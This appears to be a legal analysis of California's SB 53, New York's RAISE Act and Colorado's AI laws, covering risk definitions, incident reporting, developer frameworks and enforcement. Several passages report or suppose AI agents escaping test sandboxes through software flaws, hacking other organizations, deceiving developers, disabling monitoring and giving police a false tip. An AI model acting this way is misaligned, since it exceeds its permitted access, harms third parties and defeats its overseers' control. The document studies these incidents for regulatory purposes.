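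The July text defined a "dangerous capability" by what a model could do, whether or not harm was likely, so a developer could have recognized one from a test result alone. The enacted text moved these abilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. They now matter only as part of a foreseeable and material risk of a very large disaster, although the words "could pose" in the framework provision make this change smaller.

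The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. A year later, Newsom's order on loss-of-control incidents also asked for recommendations on independently verifying frameworks and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

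### The finding on due care

SB 53 mentions care once, in the legislative findings that precede its operative provisions. The legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking "due care", which should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This standard resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence.

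The finding does not create a duty of care. It describes what safety will depend on but does not order developers to do anything, and the penalty clause does not refer to it. California courts can use findings to interpret unclear provisions but do not generally treat them as a source of rights or duties. If a large frontier developer published a framework with two sentences on biological weapons, the state could cite the finding and the clause on liberal interpretation to argue that the framework was not detailed enough to comply with the act. It could not sue the developer simply for taking too little care.

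The findings could be more useful in a lawsuit by people a model had injured. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so they could still sue for negligence, and a developer could lose even if it had followed its framework exactly. The court would decide under ordinary negligence law whether the developer owed them a duty of care. But another finding lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers of systems that companies develop without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". That would make it difficult for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen those kinds of harm.

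## How did New York's RAISE Act change between passage and amendment?

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous losses. The act as amended in March 2026 has no such ban. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and imposes most of California's disclosure duties, but it requires faster incident reports than California does and lets a regulator write rules.

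### Critical harm

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centers on "critical harm", which it defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm counts only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model "caused or materially enabled" it in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

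The definition describes a result rather than a risk, so it does not need words like "foreseeable" or "material". It also has no "single incident" condition, so the state could add up an AI agent's many small thefts without arguing about whether they were a single incident.

The definition of critical harm covers a wider range of crimes than California's law does. Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant starts a fire that destroys $1.2 billion of equipment and injures nobody. A person who did this deliberately would commit arson, so the fire could count as critical harm. California's definition does not list arson, so California would have to argue that the agent had carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

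The June text applied to any company, regardless of revenue, that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's outputs.

### The ban on unreasonable risk

Under the June text, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place to prevent such a risk. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could also apply to a model used only in-house.

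The bill did not define "unreasonable", but a court would probably have used the balancing test from negligence law. The ban did not depend on what the developer knew, so a developer that released an untested model with an unreasonable risk could not defend itself by saying it had not noticed the risk. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the danger at the time.

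Developers would therefore have had to look for risks, much as under the 2024 Colorado Act. They would also have had to publish a safety and security protocol describing in detail how they tested whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it could evade control. Their test records would have had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

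ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the bill resembled California's vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban. The New York bill did not require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

### Harm done through another person

An attack with a biological weapon normally involves a human who misuses the model. Under the June text, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would count as the result of a developer's activities only if all of these conditions were met:

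- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities".
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Suppose a group uses a chat model to grow a dangerous virus and kills 150 people. The model was a substantial factor if it solved laboratory problems that the group could not, but not if it only corrected the spelling in their notes. The last condition is easy to meet if an inexpensive filter would have blocked the group's questions, and harder to meet if the group would have found a way around every safeguard then available.

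The middle condition is the most demanding. A reasonable company would have had to foresee that an attack would *probably* follow from what the developer did, not just that one was possible. The bill gave no percentage, but in ordinary usage a probable event is more likely than not, or at least quite likely.

The difference is large for rare disasters. Suppose a developer's own experts estimate a 1% chance each year that someone will use its model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The attack is foreseeable, since the developer has foreseen it, and the expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year, so Judge Hand's formula could justify expensive precautions. But an attack with a 1% chance is not a probable consequence of releasing the model, and the probable-consequence test, unlike materiality in securities law, does not account for severity.

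The test also left open whether it had to be probable that the particular attacker would act, or only that some user would. If each of a model's 10 million users has a one-in-10-million chance of attempting an attack, the chance that at least one will try is about 63%. The bill referred to "the intervening human actor's conduct", which suggests that the particular attacker's conduct had to be probable. On that reading, the state would almost never win, because hardly any product makes it probable that a particular person will commit mass murder.

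Because this test was part of the definition of critical harm, a developer could have argued that a 1% risk of a terrorist attack was not a risk of "critical harm" and so fell outside the ban on unreasonable risk. The state could have answered that the test concerned harm a person had already "inflicted" and conduct that "was" foreseeable, so it settled responsibility after a disaster and did not apply to decisions about release. The state's reading fits the purpose of the bill better, since the ban would otherwise rarely have covered weapons, but the developer's argument would have been a serious one.

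### How the governor rewrote the bill

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive it until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Before signing a bill, New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsor and legislative leaders. These range from technical adjustments to much larger changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes in its next session.

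Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing a text almost identical to California's SB 53, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, found this version too weak to accept, and the talks stalled for a time. The two sides eventually used SB 53 as the base and strengthened it in several places. Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, and the amendment, Senate Bill 8828, on March 27, 2026.

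The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the June text and postpones the start date to January 1, 2027. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after becoming law, so it may technically have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed the postponement.

In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That reasonably describes the ban on unreasonable risk, but the phrase that replaced it at the center of the act, "foreseeable and material risk", is hardly more specific. Developers gained certainty mainly because they now have a list of documents to produce and no longer have to justify releasing a model.

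The governor also wanted to match California. In a press release quoted by LexBlog, Hochul described the result as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Matching California partly addresses the complaint that developers face a different law in every state. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that a White House official repeated this complaint in September 2026, warning that a "patchwork" of state laws would undermine innovation. DWT thinks both states' laws could still be prime targets for a federal challenge.

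When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). After the deal, he told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Their claims are fair as comparisons with California, but the June bill would have been much stronger.

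Bores said some in the industry had presented SB 53 as that ceiling, and Gounardes accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to write their own safety laws. Both accounts come from the industry's opponents, though developers did get most of what treating SB 53 as a ceiling would imply. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach, apparently because the governor gave more weight to business concerns.

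### What New York dropped and what it borrowed

The table compares the main provisions of the two texts.

| Subject | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 | Same as California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing power | More than $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | Yes |
| Harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion, in a single incident | Yes |
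| Misuse by another person | "Probable consequence" test | No separate test | Yes |
| Release of a model | Not allowed if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Yes |
| Published plan | "Reasonable protections" and a detailed testing procedure | How the developer "handles" ten subjects, "in detail" | Nearly |
| False statements | Developer must not make them "knowingly" | Exception for good faith and reasonableness | Yes |
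| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | No, California allows 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for a first violation |

The amendment removed the probable-consequence test, which widened the range of risks the act covers. A developer whose experts estimate a 1% chance of a terrorist attack can no longer argue that the attack is irrelevant because it is improbable. The attack is foreseeable, and a court that took severity into account could easily find the risk material. But the developer no longer has to withhold the model. The amended act still allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but it does not specify how a court should decide.

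Using revenue to decide which companies have most of the duties favors young companies. City & State notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing. It adds that the test in the version passed in June would have covered more companies from countries such as China, where developers tend to have lower revenue.

New York's and California's requirements for published plans are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical. But California's developers must describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York's must describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. New York could therefore object more easily than California to a framework that devoted one vague sentence to outside evaluators. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at DWT, told the Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the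 amended act's framework places more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation than the original protocol did. But the protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections, so the state could have challenged weak protections even if the developer had described them accurately.

The amended act is stricter than the June text about some false statements. The June text would have required the state to prove that a developer knew its statement was false or misleading. Under the amended act, as in California, a developer can violate the law by carelessly making a false statement.

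New York did not adopt California's whistleblower provisions. However, its attorney general, Letitia James, has publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development, according to Spangler.

### Seventy-two hours and a reasonable belief

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) contrasts this with California, where developers must report only incidents they definitely know about.

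This standard is somewhere between actual and constructive knowledge. The deadline starts to run only once the developer actually learns the facts, but the developer cannot delay it by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers see signs in the logs that a model has deceived them and disabled its monitoring, in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. They confirm it on Friday. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York deadline was 9 a.m. on Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and had 15 days from then.

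The 72 hours do not begin if nobody reads the logs, even if a careful developer would have checked them. The provision also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. A junior engineer might see the logs days before anyone with authority to file a report.

DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a passage from Hochul's memo that mentions only the first trigger, a determination that an incident has occurred. The memo also said that if someone unaffiliated with the developer has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows. The amended act does not include that sentence, but it does not prevent developers from explaining what they do not know.

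The June text had almost the same deadline and triggers as the amended act, but it covered many more incidents. A theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting without a user's request was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended act uses the narrower list in California's SB 53. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 could well have been reportable under the June text, but most harmless escapes would not be reportable under either the amended act or SB 53.

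### The new office and the penalties

The amended act creates an office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the cybersecurity of financial companies. DIGIT receives incident reports from developers and the public. Large developers must also send it confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer chooses the alternative schedule. From 2028, DIGIT must report each year on incidents and recommend changes to the act.

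DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and people the state can contact, but it does not have to describe any risks. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a valid statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with more than $500 million, although other penalties are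 possible.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers face these penalties, which cover the same kinds of violation as California's. DWT's 2025 article reports that Hochul preferred a flat maximum of $1 million, so the higher figure for repeat violations was a concession to the legislature.

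Under the June text, the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, for example to stop a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The penalty section of the amended act no longer mentions injunctions.

State officials began preparing for enforcement in the fall of 2026. On September 21, Hochul announced deputy director Marc Gilman as DIGIT's first full-time employee. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later James announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

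### Could the office define "foreseeable" or "material"?

Section 1429 allows DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as for information about what happened after an incident. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some provisions of the amended act differ markedly from California's law. This power is one of the clearest differences, since according to DWT the agency that oversees SB 53 has no comparable power.

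The office could probably explain by rule what "foreseeable" and "material" mean. The act defines neither word, and a developer cannot assess "foreseeable and material" risks without deciding what both mean. For example, a rule could treat a risk as foreseeable if another developer has reported it or independent researchers have demonstrated it. The office could also set a probability above which developers must treat a risk as material, or require them to publish and justify their own threshold.

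A developer could object that section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication requirements, but this objection is weak because the general power to implement the act comes before the passage on reporting and does not depend on it. An objection that the legislature had already defined catastrophic risk would succeed against a rule that contradicted the definition. DIGIT could not lower the threshold to ten deaths or make developers treat trivial risks as material. It also could not easily restore the ban on unreasonable risk, which the legislature removed from the act.

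If the office defined the words, New York and California could interpret the same sentence differently. A developer that dismissed a risk as immaterial under its own reading of SB 53 might have to assess it under New York's rule. This would weaken Hochul's "unified benchmark", but developers would know more about what New York expected of them.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed such a rule so far. Spangler's article in September and EconoTimes' in November describe the office's hiring, registration and reporting work but mention no draft rules. The act sets no deadline for such rules, so developers may have to interpret both words themselves when the act takes effect on January 1.

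Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could also look into a kill switch for AI models. DIGIT could probably require developers to disclose whether they have one, but ordering them to build one would go well beyond reporting and probably need new legislation. In November, Hochul said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

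## What have developers and regulators done under SB 53 so far?

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so large developers have applied their own interpretations during the law's first year. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published cover more kinds of danger than the act does, but they contain few fixed limits. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations' computers. Neither accusation has been proven.

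### The published frameworks

Anthropic published its framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic uses tiers to evaluate how capable its models are in each area.

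xAI, the company that sued Colorado, has published two frameworks. xAI (2025) dated the first December 30, two days before the law took effect, and xAI (2026) replaced it on June 30. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out between them, on May 28, 2026. The table compares these three documents.

| Framework | Risks named | Threshold | How the company looks for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
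| xAI, December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Numeric limits on two tests | Work with outside experts; monitoring of Grok's public use on X |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, plus an overall judgment | Internal research; advice from academics, industry and governments |
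| xAI, June 2026 | The same four as OpenAI | "Acceptable" risk, without numbers | A list of possible risks, drawn up and analyzed for each model |

xAI's first framework quotes the main part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, though not the exclusions, and covers other risks too. It also promises stronger safeguards when a user's request poses a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence, which is arguably a lower bar than "material". OpenAI repeats "foreseeable and material" but applies it to "severe harm" in general. It mentions more than 50 deaths only as an example and leaves out serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people could still qualify.

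All three documents cover models that help human hackers, although SB 53's definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's framework and xAI's second framework also cover harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the act does not mention. The companies probably included it because of European law. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI cites the same code as the source of its categories.

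It is unclear whether a developer violates SB 53 by breaking a promise about a risk the act does not cover. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could argue that its passages on manipulation are voluntary. The state could reply that OpenAI describes the whole document as its framework under SB 53.

Under xAI's first framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These numeric limits are easy to apply, but they do not measure the chance of a disaster. If the biology and chemistry test had 1,000 questions, a model could answer 49 and pass. One of those answers might solve the hardest step in making a nerve agent, even if the other 48 were useless to an attacker.

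OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT, the help counts even if other chatbots now offer it too. This is consistent with SB 53, which excludes publicly available information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

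None of OpenAI's tiers marks the point at which a risk becomes catastrophic in the legal sense. OpenAI considers how large and how likely a harm is, much as courts do when they assess materiality in securities law, and then whether its safeguards are sufficient. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so. That practice goes beyond known risks and fits the word "foreseeable" well.

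xAI's second framework drops both numeric limits from its sections on risk. Two of its sentences about remaining risk match OpenAI's word for word, including a reference to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework describes its tiers, but the risk sections of xAI's do not. If a model answered 6% of the restricted questions, the state could have shown that releasing it broke the first framework. Under the second, the state would have to argue about what xAI considered acceptable.

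Both companies allow for risks outside their lists. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and names sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. OpenAI reviews its framework every 12 months and considers changes in capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. These methods are reasonable, but neither company commits to investigating a new kind of risk once there is a specified amount of evidence for it.

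Both of xAI's frameworks describe exact scenarios for loss of control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The second took effect weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. xAI would struggle to use that description to argue that loss of control is unforeseeable, because the company names the risk and tests its models for behavior that could increase it.

### The Midas Project's allegation

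In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's older plan for managing severe risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

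OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

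SB 53 does not specify whose interpretation of an ambiguous framework prevails. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. There is a good case for doing the same with these frameworks, because a developer could otherwise escape a commitment by wording it loosely. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the passage ambiguous.

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A sincere belief that the new model lacked this ability might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exception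 covers false or misleading statements but not a failure to follow a framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The episode therefore shows how a dispute under SB 53 can arise, but not how a court would resolve it.

The same complaint would be harder to make today. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. But its framework for SB 53 is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not tie any particular safeguard to a tier. It calls for "appropriate" measures and rules out deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A watchdog would have to show that OpenAI had skipped part of its process or had released a model despite judging the risk unacceptable, rather than just point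 to a missing safeguard.

### The agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorneys general from several states wrote in a letter that an agent had escaped its test environment by exploiting a software vulnerability (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

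Other developers had this problem too. SHOOTonline reported that Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a "misconfiguration" during a test by an outside contractor. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a private lawsuit, cites press reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

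These were serious safety incidents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 required a report only if they fell into one of its four categories of "critical safety incident". Two of those categories, unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury. The published accounts describe break-ins and misuse of computers, but no injuries.

The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The act's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight, so the state could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also have shut down hospitals. On that view, the risk was catastrophic and the attack was a small example of the harm it could cause. OpenAI could answer that the act requires the catastrophic risk itself to materialize, and that the intrusion had no prospect of causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's argument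 seems stronger for an attack on a platform that stores AI models, but it would be weaker if the agents had gained control of hospital equipment, even if staff had stopped them before anyone was hurt.

The last category requires no injury. According to the text that CounselStack reproduces, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that exploits a software flaw defeats a control but may not deceive anyone. The state would have a much stronger case if the agents also falsified logs or disguised their internet traffic. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape, which could mean that the agents hid their activity or that OpenAI monitored them badly.

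The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. This exclusion might not help OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the testers.

On these facts, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack only if the agents had deceived the company. Governor Newsom's September request for recommendations on widening the definition supports this reading, because it suggests that the definition now excludes some loss-of-control incidents. If the attack was reportable, the 15-day reporting period began when OpenAI discovered the incident, not when it missed the first warning signs. New York's reporting period could have started with those signs under the state's reasonable-belief standard, if OpenAI's staff had seen them.

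The attack may matter more as a possible violation of OpenAI's framework. In the framework's security section, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) with limited outgoing connections by default, and that it monitors its environments continuously. The California Department of Justice alleges that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable" and that OpenAI failed to oversee it properly.

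OpenAI could reply that it promised a sandbox but did not promise that it was unbreakable. It could add that its risk assessment process applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Neither reply is a good answer to the promise of continuous monitoring, which is in the separate section on security. If agents attacked another company for more than two days and OpenAI did not notice, the state could argue that nobody was monitoring them continuously.

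### Official action in California

Attorney General Rob Bonta was preparing to enforce AI laws by February, when Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that he was building an AI accountability program. At the time, his office was also investigating xAI over sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, which fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

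After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena around the end of September and said the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported at the same time that Bonta was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

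On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. The older laws also let the state seek what Bonta wants, a court order for OpenAI to stop its risky testing, while SB 53's enforcement clause offers only civil penalties.

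In its complaint, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The allegation involves both actual knowledge of the models' abilities and foreseeability of the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. Similar allegations could support a case under SB 53 if the statements concerned catastrophic risk and the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

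OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. His point about other laboratories helps OpenAI if it means that even careful developers cannot yet prevent such escapes. But it also weakens any claim that the attack was a surprise, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

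The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and confidential summaries. SB 53 also requires it to publish a yearly report of anonymized incident information, beginning on January 1, 2027. That report could show how many incidents the office reviewed in the law's first year, but it will be less useful for judging how many incidents developers missed or decided not to report. According to the law firm O'Melveny, state agencies must also help keep the law's requirements current as the technology changes.

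### Can anyone check whether developers comply?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned that California would have no systematic way to check compliance, and the law's first year largely supports this criticism. A watchdog group raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the victim of the July attack alerted OpenAI to it. No routine state inspection uncovered either problem, because the act does not provide for any.

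The law's supporters can reply that the state can enforce a published promise. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it emphasized that developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, so a developer that breaks a promise risks a further violation if it claims to have kept it.

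The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this reply some support. The Midas Project could compare the commitments and the safety report that OpenAI had published, and it would have had little basis for a complaint without them. But outsiders could not determine whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had designed and run the relevant tests.

A subpoena can help, but it may be slow. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state struggled to learn what had happened at one company even with subpoena power. Regular independent audits, which legislators removed from the bill in 2025, would have given California another source of evidence, but only from 2030.

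OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, after lobbying against the bill the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That possibility is a reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposals, but it does not show that ARI's criticism is wrong.

More precise promises would make violations easier to prove, but not necessarily easier to discover. xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions was very precise, but the questions came from an internal test it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. If xAI had released a model that answered 6% of them, the public would probably have learned of the violation only if someone with access to the results had disclosed them.

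## What would have to be proved to show that a risk was missed unlawfully?

A company can miss a serious risk without breaking any of the AI laws in Colorado, California or New York. To win a case, the state must prove a particular breach, and what it has to prove differs from law to law.

| Law | What the state must prove about knowledge | Conduct that breaks the law | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
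| 2024 Colorado Act | The company knew of the risk of discrimination, or a reasonable company would have foreseen it | Failing to take reasonable care, or leaving the risk out of a required document | No |
| 2026 Colorado Act | The developer knew of the risk | Failing to tell deployers about it | No |
| SB 53 | Usually nothing; for incident reports, that the developer discovered the incident | Publishing a deficient document, breaking its own framework, making a misleading statement or failing to report an incident | Only for three of the four kinds of reportable incident |
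| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Nothing for the ban on unreasonable risk; for false statements, that the developer knew they were false | Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, among other breaches | Not for the ban |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Usually nothing; for incident reports, that the developer had determined that an incident occurred or had learned enough to reasonably believe so | The same kinds of breach as in SB 53 | Only for three of the four kinds of reportable incident |

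In a civil case, the state normally has to show that each element is more likely true than not. Courts often require a party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, so a developer accused under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act of making a misleading statement would probably have to show that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

### Evidence of what a company knew

The best evidence of actual knowledge is usually a dated test result and a record of who read it. For example, under the 2026 Colorado Act, the state could show that a vendor's engineers found in March that its hiring software passed women less often than men, and that the documentation the vendor sent to employers in April left this out. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the vendor would have a weak defense if it argued only that the engineers never told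 the person who wrote the documentation.

The state would have more trouble proving that the company knew of a risk if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. One employee might know that the software marks down applicants with career breaks, and another that most of these applicants are women. Courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge.

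Internal messages can show that employees read a result and understood it. This matters because the Supreme Court held in *Sulyma* that a person does not necessarily know what is in a document they received. An engineer's reply asking for a fix would prove that the engineer knew of the result.

Complaints are weaker evidence. If one rejected applicant writes that the software is biased, the vendor knows only that someone has alleged bias. Forty similar complaints from women with career breaks would make it much harder for the vendor to deny that it knew of the problem, especially if its staff had discussed the complaints.

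The laws help preserve some of this evidence. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The 2024 Colorado Act, as enacted, requires deployers to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after they stop using a system. It also lets developers give the attorney general documents without losing attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a vendor can't keep a pass rate confidential just by emailing it to its lawyer.

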